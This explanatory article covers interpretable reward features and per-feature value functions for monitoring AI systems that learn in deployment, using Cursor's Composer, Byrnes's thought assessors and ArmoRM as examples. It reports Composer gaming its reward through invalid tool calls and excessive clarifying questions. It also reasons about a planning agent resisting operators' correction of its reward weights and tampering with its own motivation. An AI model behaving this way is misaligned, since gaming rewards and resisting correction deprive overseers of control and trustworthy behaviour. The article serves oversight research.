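# Interpretable reward features for monitoring the values of AI systems that learn in deployment

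## Reward, reward features and learning after deployment

Interpretable reward features are named, measurable properties of an AI system's behaviour, such as "the statement is true", from which developers build the reward used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a reward is a number the system receives for an action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers have mostly done this training before release and then left the system alone until the next version. Some systems now keep learning while customers use them, and their values can come to differ from those of the version developers tested. One proposal for detecting this is to keep the reward divided into parts that operators can read, and to measure those parts on a schedule whether or not anyone has reported a problem. These periodic checks differ from post-hoc diagnosis, in which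 engineers look for the cause of a bad behaviour after someone has flagged it.

### Reward function, policy, reward model and value function

A reward function is the rule that scores what a system does. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives one small enough to take in at a glance. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model proposes the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. They can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which comes to p − 0.25 and is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Nobody writes the 25% rule into the model; it follows from the three numbers. (Cursor's production reward is more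 complicated, since it also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.)

The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do. In Tab, the policy is the model, which decides at every keystroke whether to suggest something and what to suggest.

Tab's reward depends only on a key press. Whether an answer is good is harder to put into a rule, so developers usually train a reward model, a neural network that serves as the reward function. Wu (2025) describes the common method in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of how language models learn from rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The language model is then trained on these scores in place of human judgment. Wu counts interpretability among the weak points of single-number rewards. An operator can't tell from a score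 of 0.84, for example, what earned it.

A value function is a learned prediction of the future reward that follows from a situation, an action or a plan. It matters because rewards often come late. When a support agent asks for an order number, the question does not solve the problem, but it makes a solution more likely two messages later, and a good value function gives the question credit for that. Some systems have no separate value function. Wu notes that GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with their average.

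### The reward as a weighted sum

When developers build a reward from features, the simplest form is a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_i φ_i

Here φ_i is the feature score, which measures how strongly one piece of behaviour shows feature i. The feature weight w_i sets how much that feature counts, and Σ adds the products over all the features. This form is long-standing and common. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite a standard exercise in which a simulated figure learns to walk. Its hand-made reward function rewards staying upright and moving forward and penalises control effort, so one of its three features has a negative weight.

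A policy acts many times, and what it does now affects what it meets later. The feature expectation covers the whole run:

μ_i = E[Σ γ^t φ_i]

The sum now runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, with φ_i scored at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. E is the average over the situations the policy is likely to encounter and the actions it is likely to take. μ_i is therefore the expected discounted total of feature i under the policy.

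Yu and colleagues define the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise as the expected discounted total of the reward, J = E[Σ γ^t R]. Put the weighted sum in place of R, and since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

J = Σ w_i μ_i.

The feature expectations split the total reward into one number per feature. They depend on the policy and the world it acts in, but for a given policy they don't change with the feature weights. An operator who has measured them can therefore calculate what the policy would be worth under different weights without running it again.

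All this helps an operator only if the features are legible, meaning that each feature's name and score correctly describe what the system earns reward for. If a feature called "statements true" actually responded to a confident tone, the arithmetic would work the same way and show no sign of the error.

### A support assistant at launch

Suppose the operators of a customer-support assistant reward three features: solving the customer's problem, making true statements and winning the user's approval. At launch, the feature weights are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A customer writes that his video calls keep freezing and that he chose the cheapest internet plan after careful research. The assistant can give one of two replies, both of which include the router setting that stops the freezing. The candid reply also tells him that his plan is too slow for several calls at once, which he dislikes reading.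 The flattering reply praises his research and wrongly assures him that the plan can handle anything.

| Reward feature | Feature weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Statements true | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3 |
| User approval | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.84** | **0.72** |

Both replies solve the problem, so the difference in reward depends on truth and approval. The candid answer earns 0.28 more reward for truth (0.40 × 0.7) and 0.16 less for approval (0.20 × 0.8). Its total is 0.12 higher, so training at these weights makes candour more likely.

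Feature expectations matter once the customer asks more than one question. Suppose he asks three in a session, each question allows the same two replies, and γ is 0.9. With discounting, the three steps count as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 steps. A policy that is always candid has feature expectations of 2.71 for problems solved, 2.71 for truth and 0.54 for approval, worth 2.28 in total. A policy that always flatters has 2.71 for problems solved, 0.81 for truth and 2.71 for approval, worth 1.95.

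If the assistant now flatters one time in five, the total reward falls from 2.28 to 2.21, a drop of about 3% that an operator could easily put down to noise. The expectation for approval rises 80%, from 0.54 to 0.98. An operator who looks only at the total would probably miss the change, but would easily notice it by looking at each feature separately.

### Three things "the system's values" can mean

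People who ask whether a system's values have changed may have any of three things in mind.

When people talk about an AI system's values, they may mean the feature weights in its reward, which for the support assistant are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Operators who set these weights by hand can look them up. People may also mean the predictions of the value function, which reflect the situations and plans the system has learned to treat as promising. Or they may mean what the policy pursues, which is the outcomes its choices bring about and keep bringing about when circumstances change. Feature expectations are evidence of what the policy pursues, but only in the circumstances where they were measured.

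Value predictions can differ from what the current reward function would give, because they were learned from past rewards. If the operators raise the weight on truth tomorrow, a value function trained under the old weights will keep predicting the old totals until new experience corrects it. Sometimes there is no separate prediction to inspect. Jain supposes that Cursor's Tab has formed some internal estimate of whether the user will accept a suggestion, but Cursor did not train that estimate as a separate component. If it exists, it is somewhere inside the policy.

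A policy can also pursue something other than what the reward's designers intended. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), a company post, describes an example from the training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, on the reactions of live users. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and its developers at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it would probably fail, and training made such calls more common. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

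The second episode was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. No designer had intended to reward broken calls or the avoidance of work, so a list of the intended features would not have revealed either problem. The evidence for the second came from measuring Composer's behaviour over time.

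Inferring the reward from behaviour is also unreliable. Yu and colleagues point out that several different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is the central difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward from an expert's actions. For example, the support assistant chooses the candid answer whenever 0.7 times the weight on truth is more than 0.8 times the weight on approval. The launch weights of 0.40 and 0.20 meet this condition easily, while weights of 0.33 and 0.27 barely meet it, yet both produce the same choice between these two answers. An operator who saw only the choice could not tell whether the reward favoured the candid answer by a wide margin or was close to favouring the other one. Checks on a learning system therefore need to cover both the reward and the behaviour, as well as the value predictions if the system has them in readable form.

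### Forms of deployment learning

Deployment learning means changes to a system's weights or stored memory that come from experience after release. Some forms of it are much harder to check than others.

A weight update changes the numbers inside the neural network. These network weights, which may number in the billions and have no individual names, are distinct from the feature weights w_i. One update can alter behaviour on subjects unrelated to the experience that prompted it, and engineers cannot tell what the system has learned just by comparing the old numbers with the new ones. With written memory, the system or a person writes down a lesson, and software gives the model the relevant lessons when a similar case comes up. The network itself does not change, and an operator can read, correct or delete the lessons. Some designs instead store compressed internal activity of the network,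 which nobody can read as prose.

Written memory can change what the policy pursues without changing the reward. Suppose the support assistant saves the note "customers rate us higher when we leave out the caveats". Its feature weights are still 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so checking only the weights would reveal no problem.

Change is bounded if something limits how far the system can move from the version that its developers tested before release. A fixed-size notes file does this to some degree, as does regularly resetting the system to its launch version. Change is unbounded if each update builds on the last without such a limit. Evidence from before release then becomes weaker as updates accumulate, whereas it keeps some of its value if change is bounded. Even then, some short notes can do a lot of harm.

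If each customer's copy of a system learns separately, a bad lesson affects only that customer, but the operator has as many versions to check as there are customers. If the copies share updates, one user's correction helps everyone, but a mistake also reaches everyone, often before anyone has looked at it.

### Products that learn from use

Cursor has published the most detailed accounts of a commercial product whose network weights change during use. Tab was its first. When Jain wrote in September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor was putting out new versions several times daily at a time when most providers trained on fixed datasets and released a model every few months. The reason for the hurry is mathematical. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which relies on the formula

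∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here θ is the network weights and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The left side is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the expected reward, which here is the reward of a single suggestion. The right side shows how to estimate this direction from observed actions, by making each one more or less probable according to the reward it earned. The average must be over actions of the current policy, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new version to users and collect new data. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

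Composer has a longer cycle of about five hours. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor distils billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. All users of a given version share the update. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and reported by the company itself. They also measure what users do with the product, which is close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence about anything users would not notice.

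It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither announcement mentions learning from live users. Cursor's usage data was still used to train new models. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's editor. This is learning from deployment in a looser sense, because a new model trained on old logs has its own release and can be fully tested before it. An update every few hours leaves time only for automated tests that finish in that interval.

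Other firms now sell the loop as a service. Inc. Russia reported in autumn 2026 on Trajectory, a start-up whose customers connect an open model to their working applications and collect data on how well it performs. The platform then uses the data to retrain the model automatically. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which train models on contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders say their approach resembles recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, but maintain that it is much safer because people keep control of the training. The report does not describe what that control consists of, which is what anyone planning checks most needs to know.

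Written memory is further along in that a person can approve each lesson. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with a data-analysis agent for an invented retailer. A user asks for the number of orders in 2025, gets 11,450, and clicks thumbs-down with the comment that the count looks too high. The agent had included test orders, and the correct figure is 10,891. A language model reads the complaint and the record of how the agent reached its answer, then drafts a question about whether test orders belong in the count. The person responsible for the data answers it and approves a rule that excludes them. When a different user later asks about the first half of 2026, the agent retrieves the rule and returns the correct count of 5,451 instead of 5,734. The first user's complaint has changed the answer the second user gets without any change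 to the network's weights.

PromptQL's *AI Tool That Learns From Team Corrections and Gets Smarter Over Time* (2026), a vendor's post from November, describes a similar arrangement in a product for office teams. A colleague corrects an answer in the conversation, edits the entry that the software suggests and adds it to a wiki that the agent uses for the whole team. In both arrangements, the reviewer judges whether a single lesson is correct. Approving lessons one at a time does not establish how fifty of them together will affect the agent's behaviour.

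## Keeping the parts of the reward separate inside the agent

The support assistant's reward has three named parts, but ordinary training software adds them up before the learning algorithm receives anything. The value function then learns to predict a single total. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed keeping the parts separate in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual work people can do.)

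Byrnes had two complaints about single-number value functions. The first is that the number doesn't distinguish between different motives. If engineers find an AI thinking about how to organise its own thinking, it may be trying to work more efficiently or planning to sabotage their monitoring tools, and the value prediction is high in both cases. The second is that old predictions fade slowly after the reward changes. Byrnes imagines a person who suddenly stops caring about admiration. He soon stops telling jokes, but he may take months to lose interest in watching football, which he unknowingly took up to fit in with his friends.

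### One prediction per reward feature

Byrnes's agent receives the feature scores as a list, or vector, and learns a separate value function for each. It does so by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. For feature i the update is

V_i(s) ← V_i(s) + α δ_i, where δ_i = φ_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s).

V_i(s) is the predicted discounted total of feature i from situation s onward, s′ is the next situation, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The prediction error δ_i is what the agent has just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

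Suppose the support assistant asks a customer for his router model and then gives the candid answer, which scores 1 for solving the problem, 1 for truth and 0.2 for approval. The question itself scores 0 on all three. All predictions start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. After one session, the predictions for the moment before the answer have moved halfway to the answer's scores, reaching 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The predictions for the moment before the question are still 0, because the agent updated them while its predictions for the answer were still 0. After the second session, the predictions for the moment before the question are 0.225, 0.225 and 0.045, and with enough sessions they settle at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.18.

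The agent adds the value components together only when it compares options. For each option it calculates V = Σ w_i V_i, and it prefers the option with the highest total. Policy learning is unchanged. The agent sums the prediction errors using the same feature weights, and the total strengthens or weakens its tendency to repeat the action it just took.

None of this changes behaviour by itself. Multiply each component's update by its weight, add them all, and the result is

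V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)],

which is the ordinary update for a single reward. The match is exact if the agent stores its predictions in a table. It is only approximate in a neural network whose value functions share layers, since training one of them also alters the others.

### Reading where a plan's value comes from

Suppose the assistant could open with a compliment instead of the question, and the compliment leads to the flattering answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the compliment also scores 0 by itself. The table gives the settled predictions for both openings, with their totals at the launch weights (0.40, 0.40 and 0.20) and at a second set of weights (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30).

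| Opening | Problem solved | Statements true | User approval | Total, launch weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.684 |
| Compliment | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.648 | 0.711 |

An ordinary value function would store only one of the totals for each opening. With separate components, an operator can see that approval contributes 0.18 of the compliment's 0.648 at launch weights, and 0.036 of the question's 0.756. The operator can see this before the assistant has written either answer. Byrnes argues that this method works however many steps separate a thought from the reward that makes it attractive, and even if nobody understands the thought.

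In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues had already used such readings to explain agents' choices. They subtract one action's predictions from another's to get the first action's advantage or disadvantage on each component. When there are many components, they pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The candid answer's advantage on truth outweighs its disadvantage on approval, so truth alone explains the choice.

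Separate predictions can be badly wrong if the agent learns each one as if it would from then on do whatever was best for that component alone. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained its components this way. In a small grid world called Cliffworld, an agent trained with this method stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The gold component predicted that the agent would collect gold after any move that kept the episode going, and the treasure component predicted that it would still get the treasure. The sum of these predictions was therefore higher for walking into the wall than for taking the treasure.

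The remedy is to find the next action a⁺ with the highest total across all components, and to move every component's prediction towards φ_i + γQ_i(s′, a⁺), where Q_i is component i's value function for an action in a situation. Each component then learns what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for predictions stored in a table and under standard conditions, this method reaches the best policy and the correct components. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in Cliffworld their network's components nearly matched the true values.

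In their second test, an agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft. It received +100 for landing or −100 for crashing, and the designers had added smaller "shaping" rewards, for example for low velocity, to guide learning. The researchers could see from the components that even close to the ground, the shaping rewards determined almost every choice and the penalty for crashing had hardly any effect. They could not have seen this from the agent's score, because it landed well. With the hybrid architecture, some components that could only be penalties had large positive predictions. The researchers traced these to small early errors in the optimiser that grew during training. Operators could check for this problem automatically, since a feature whose score is never positive should never have a positive prediction.

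A large component can have no effect on the choice. Solving the problem contributes more than approval does to either of the assistant's openings, but it can't affect which one the assistant chooses because it contributes the same amount, 0.36, to both. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measure a component's influence by how far the preferred action moves when they leave that component out of the total. An operator needs to know this influence as well as the component's size.

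*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an agent's choice by the reward it expects, notably through reward decomposition. But the reward components in Cliffworld and the landing task are quantities such as fuel burned and distance from the pad, which a simulator can measure exactly. These tasks provide no evidence that a learned score for truthfulness would measure truthfulness.

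### Changing the weights while the system runs

With the second set of weights in the table, the compliment beats the question by 0.711 to 0.684. If the operators discover this and restore the launch weights, the question wins the next comparison by 0.756 to 0.648, because the six component predictions haven't changed. Byrnes compares this control to a steering wheel, which is safe only if the car responds at once.

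Byrnes had made only a cursory search of the literature, and readers pointed him to work on successor features, which had already tested this kind of reweighting. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = Σ w_i ψ_i(s, a).

Each ψ_i is a successor feature, the feature expectation for a run that begins with action a in situation s. When the reward changes, the agent only has to learn the new weights. It can then recalculate the value of every policy it has stored and take whichever action has the highest estimated value under any of them.

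In one experiment, the agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three kinds of object. The reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, over a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on reaching 4 of 12 target positions also got better at reaching the other 8.

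In the four-room experiment, some agents received features that matched the rewards exactly, while others learned their own features from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner, possibly because their features were active in more situations and so gave the agents more to learn from. Nobody had named the learned features, so developers who care only about performance may prefer features that operators can't read.

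Reweighting also has a mathematical limit. The stored predictions describe what follows under old policies, and the best policy for the new weights may be one that the agent has never tried. Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss compared with that best policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × ‖w_new − w_old‖ + ε).

φ_max is the greatest length of the vector of feature scores, w_old is the closest set of weights for which the agent has already learned a policy, and ε is the largest error in the value predictions. The guarantee weakens as the change of weights grows. For the assistant's return to its launch weights, with γ at 0.9 and perfect predictions, the bound is about 4.1, while an endless run of candid answers is worth only 8.4. The actual loss in this example would be zero, because the assistant would switch to candid answers immediately. The theorem alone would allow it to lose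 almost half.

Byrnes leaves the policy unchanged, so after the weights change it still proposes what the old reward favoured. The person who no longer cares about admiration would still think of jokes, and might tell one out of habit. Byrnes replies that telling a joke would no longer appeal to that person once he considered it. In Byrnes's view, the dangerous behaviour is inventing clever new plans, and an agent would almost certainly consult its value function while doing so. A separate policy for each component would take several times as much computation and, he thinks, add little safety.

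How well this reply works depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The agents of Barreto and Juozapaitis take whichever action has the highest predicted value, so new weights take effect at the next step. In MacGlashan's design, the policy alone selects the action and the value function only trains the policy, so new weights have no effect until further training changes the policy. Cursor's Tab and language models trained with GRPO have no separate value function to reweight. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes explains that he is concerned with a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, whose alignment problem is more like that of the agents that learned Atari games and Go than that of today's language models.

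### What the separation costs

Byrnes guesses, without reporting a measurement, that separate value functions would reduce performance or increase computing by "a few percent". He reasons that 20 outputs instead of one add little to a large network, because the final layer contains only a small fraction of the connections. He also suspects that the network might fit its predictions better if it did not have to mix unrelated rewards.

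MacGlashan and colleagues tested the part of this guess about performance on eight simulated control tasks. They started with soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains a policy network with the help of value networks. When they simply gave the value networks one output per reward component, the agents did significantly worse. The standard method keeps two value networks and uses the lower of their predictions to guard against overestimates. Taking the lower prediction separately for each component made the totals too low, so the researchers took all the components from whichever network had the lower total.

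Training one component could still undo progress on another, so they added a method called CAGrad, which adjusts each training step to help the component that is doing worst. With both changes, the agents slightly outperformed the standard method on average, though their scores varied more. Without CAGrad, agents controlling a simulated four-legged walker did worse than those trained by any other method.

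Separation therefore need not hurt performance on tasks of this size, but avoiding a loss took extra engineering. These results don't establish how much compute separation requires, and the networks used for such tasks are tiny compared with a language model.

### Thought assessors

Byrnes later included the idea in a series of posts on brain-like AGI, meaning AI that learns and plans on principles similar to those of the human brain. He revised the series in January 2026 and described the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. In the series, he calls the separate value functions "thought assessors". Each is a learned model that predicts one thing about the plan the AI is considering, such as whether it involves deceiving anyone. A formula written by the programmers calculates the plan's overall value from some of these predictions.

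Byrnes suggests three kinds of assessor. Safety assessors predict, for example, whether a plan is helpful, whether anyone will get hurt, and whether the AI would be tampering with its own code or motivation. Task assessors predict progress toward a goal, such as a better solar panel. The third kind exists only for interpretability. Byrnes imagines 30,000 of these, one for each word in a dictionary, each predicting whether the plan has something to do with its word. Software would record their outputs for the programmers, but the outputs would never enter the reward. He hopes that even very many of them would need little extra computation, but says he doesn't know.

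Keeping this third kind out of the reward helps with monitoring. If a score helps decide which plans the AI chooses, the AI's search for high-value plans will also find plans that mistakenly get a good score. A score that software only logs doesn't push the search toward those plans, as long as the developers don't later train the AI to improve it.

Byrnes calls the result "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only the questions that programmers thought of in advance. One practical advantage is that assessors provide a reading with every plan, without pausing the AI. Fully inspecting the AI's internal model of the world would be harder. As Byrnes's announcement points out, that model may have millions of entries and keeps changing as the AI learns. A developer who repeatedly paused the AI to study them could lose out to a careless competitor who didn't. Still, Byrnes worries that assessors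 may give a limited, unclear and distorted view of the AI. He says that deciding whether to trust them in a very powerful AI is essentially the problem of determining whether the AI has really learned the motives its designers intended, which he doesn't claim to have solved.

The assessors learn from labelled examples. Byrnes's simplest suggestion for training them is to show the AI online videos in which people have marked, second by second, when someone is being deceptive or helpful. The programmers could then freeze the assessors before putting the AI to work, but frozen assessors may go out of date as the AI's concepts change.

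A video of Alice deceiving Bob may teach the AI to recognise deception by other people, but the programmers want an AI that avoids deceiving people itself. Byrnes considers this difference critical. He would welcome an AI that dislikes being deceptive, but would want to shut down one that dislikes deception by people, because it might try to stop them. He calls this the first-person problem. He wrote another series in 2024 partly to solve it, and reports that he now has a vague idea for a solution, with little hope that it would work.

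The alternative is to let the AI act and have reviewers label what it did. This is feasible for the support assistant, because its operators have transcripts of what it told customers. For a more powerful AI, the actions that need labels may be dangerous. In either case, reviewers can only label the lies they notice, so the training examples for "said something false" are the same as those for "got caught saying something false". An assessor named "said something false" could therefore learn to detect only the falsehoods that reviewers would catch.

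### Ways of combining the components

Someone still has to choose the formula that combines the components into one value. Byrnes thinks simple addition is probably a bad choice for a powerful AI, because a plan could do terribly on every safety assessor except one and make up for it with an enormous score on that one. In 2021 he suggested taking the minimum, so that the agent acts only if the plan scores well on every component. He now leans towards strongly diminishing returns or minimum acceptable levels, but says he knows little about the details.

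The assistant's two answers and a third, effusive answer are enough to compare these options. All three answers solve the problem. The effusive answer scores 0.3 for truth, like the flattering one, and 1.7 for approval. Square roots represent diminishing returns, and the threshold rule rejects any answer that scores below 0.8 for truth.

| Rule | Candid | Flattering | Effusive | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
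| Weighted sum | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | Effusive |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Candid |
| Truth threshold, then weighted sum | 0.84 | rejected | rejected | Candid |
| Lowest single score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Flattering and effusive tie |

Under the plain sum, enough approval makes up for any amount of falsehood. With diminishing returns, it takes more approval to make up for a falsehood, but it is still possible, and the effusive answer would win under that rule too if its approval score were 1.9. The threshold holds however high approval goes, but someone has to decide where to set it, and if it is too strict, the assistant may have no acceptable answer.

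Taking the minimum does worst here, even though it sounds the most cautious. Under this rule, a low score on any one component is enough to reject an answer, and the candid answer is rejected because of its low approval score. The rule makes sense for a set of safety features that all use the same scale, but much less sense when user approval is included.

The weighted sum works equally well on single steps and on predicted totals, but the thresholds and minimums in the last three rules don't. For example, a plan that produces a fully true answer nine times out of ten and a completely false one the tenth time has an average truth score of 0.9. The prediction passes a threshold of 0.8, although one customer in ten gets an answer that fails it. Operators who want to rule out such answers need to test each answer as well as the prediction. They can also put the curve or threshold inside a single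 feature score and leave the sum intact. MacGlashan and colleagues note that components may be nonlinear in this way, and separate value functions can still be used.

### An agent's reason to take control of the weights

An AI that plans ahead and understands how people control it will take their ability to change its weights into account. Suppose the support assistant had the second set of weights and could foresee that its operators were about to restore the first. Its current weights value a flattering answer at 0.79 and a candid one at 0.76. The correction would lead to candid answers, so a plan that prevented it would score 0.03 higher for every future answer. A system that only answers customers' questions does not make such plans, but a more capable agent might.

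One of Byrnes's readers argued that an AI could resist a change to its reward without ever having experienced one. A game-playing AI, for example, can avoid an enemy that has never killed it if it values winning and predicts that the enemy would stop it. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with preferences about future outcomes would want control of the button, other things being equal, and revised his text to say so. He admitted that he had no good plan for using real-time steering to make AI safe, and noted that it is much harder to know what an AGI is trying to do than to see where a car is going.

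One of his proposed safety assessors is meant to detect plans that tamper with the AI's own motivation, and it would have to do so even when a plan took an unfamiliar form. If the scores were simply added, its score would also have to outweigh everything the AI expected to gain, so the case for a threshold is stronger here than it is for flattery.

In his announcement, Byrnes objects to the alternative of building an AI that has no preferences about the future. The attempt might fail, he argues, and if it succeeded, the AI would achieve little and would lose out to a competitor's AI that did want to get things done. He also rejects the view that any powerful AI must care only about outcomes. People care about outcomes and about other things too, and he thinks an AI could have a stable mixture, including a wish to be helpful that leaves it open to correction. He says he is uncertain but leans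 towards pessimism about whether such a wish would stay as intended as the AI kept learning.

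## Reward models for language models with readable features

Byrnes designed his thought assessors for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Developers of today's language models can instead build readable features into the reward model in several ways, which differ mainly in where the features come from and who names them.

Most of them learn from comparisons by the same rule, the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model gives two answers the rewards r and r′, the rule puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

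P = σ(r − r′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. The support assistant's candid answer scores 0.84 and its flattering answer 0.72, so the rule predicts that 53% of people would prefer the candid one. If nine in ten do, training widens the gap between the two scores from 0.12 towards 2.2.

### Ratings for named attributes

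Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built the reward model ArmoRM from ratings. They pointed out that turning ratings into comparisons loses information. UltraFeedback, a large public collection of rated answers, has scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and honesty. When these scores are converted to comparisons, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gives the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3.

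ArmoRM is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model that gives each answer a single score. For each prompt and answer, the model's last layer produces 4,096 numbers. Wang and colleagues used linear regression to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from these numbers, with training data from eight datasets. They kept the language model frozen, so once they had saved its outputs, they could fit the regression on a CPU.

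A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and produces 19 feature weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when it asks for help with algebra. The researchers trained the gate on ten sets of comparisons by the Bradley–Terry rule, leaving the 19 scores as they were. For prompt x and answer y, the reward is

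R = Σ w_i(x) φ_i(x, y).

The gate never reads the answer, so it can't reward anything about an answer that the 19 scores leave out.

Most of the scores rose with answer length. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing it so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. An operator should therefore read the adjusted "helpfulness" as helpfulness beyond what length alone would predict, which is not quite what the raters scored. The correlation could return if the assistant's answers stopped resembling those in UltraFeedback.

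For any answer, the operator sees 19 scores and 19 weights. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a high reward that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length, which would reveal a bias towards long answers. But the weights depend on the prompt, so no single list of weights applies to every answer. Suppose a gate gives the support assistant its launch weights on 90% of messages, but on the other 10%, which come from angry customers, it lowers the weight on truth from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises the weight on approval from 0.20 to 0.35. For angry customers, the flattering answer now beats the candid one by 0.825 to 0.72. Averaged over all messages, the weights on truth and approval are 0.385 and 0.215, close enough to the launch weights that the operator might not look further. To check a gated reward, the operator therefore needs to record its weights separately for different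 kinds of prompt.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, up from 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and close to the 89.3 of a model with 340 billion parameters. It gained most on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and did slightly worse on easy chat (96.9 against 99.4). ArmoRM also learned from ratings that ordinary training can't use, so the gain may come more from the extra data than from the separate attributes.

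The main expense is the ratings. Wang and colleagues could reuse existing ones, but a company that wanted a new attribute, such as "admits uncertainty", would have to pay for thousands of new ratings.

Naming the outputs also doesn't explain how the model computes them. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, and measures how far through the network a model's preference between two answers reaches half its final strength. In Skywork, an ordinary reward model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every quality tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average, and the point varied much more between pairs of answers. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's gate and multiple outputs.

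*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) continues to develop the approach with "legible and composable reward experts." *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the problem of fixed weights. In one of its experiments, a language model learned to answer questions under two named rewards, one for correctness and one for supporting claims with citations. With fixed weights, the citation reward could come to dominate, so the paper proposes rebalancing the two during training. An operator would then have to track the weights over time, since the initial weights would no longer describe the reward.

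Most methods for explaining reward models test a preset list of attributes, such as clarity, one by one. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), they may therefore overlook specific scoring habits that nobody thought to list. RewardExplainer instead bases its explanations on concrete differences between answers that earned high and low rewards. ArmoRM also relies on preset attributes, so a habit of rewarding bullet points could be hidden inside its helpfulness score.

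### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight. A language model judges an answer against each criterion, and the weighted verdicts make up the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses criteria specific to each prompt. An automatic check, such as running a program's tests, is a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1.

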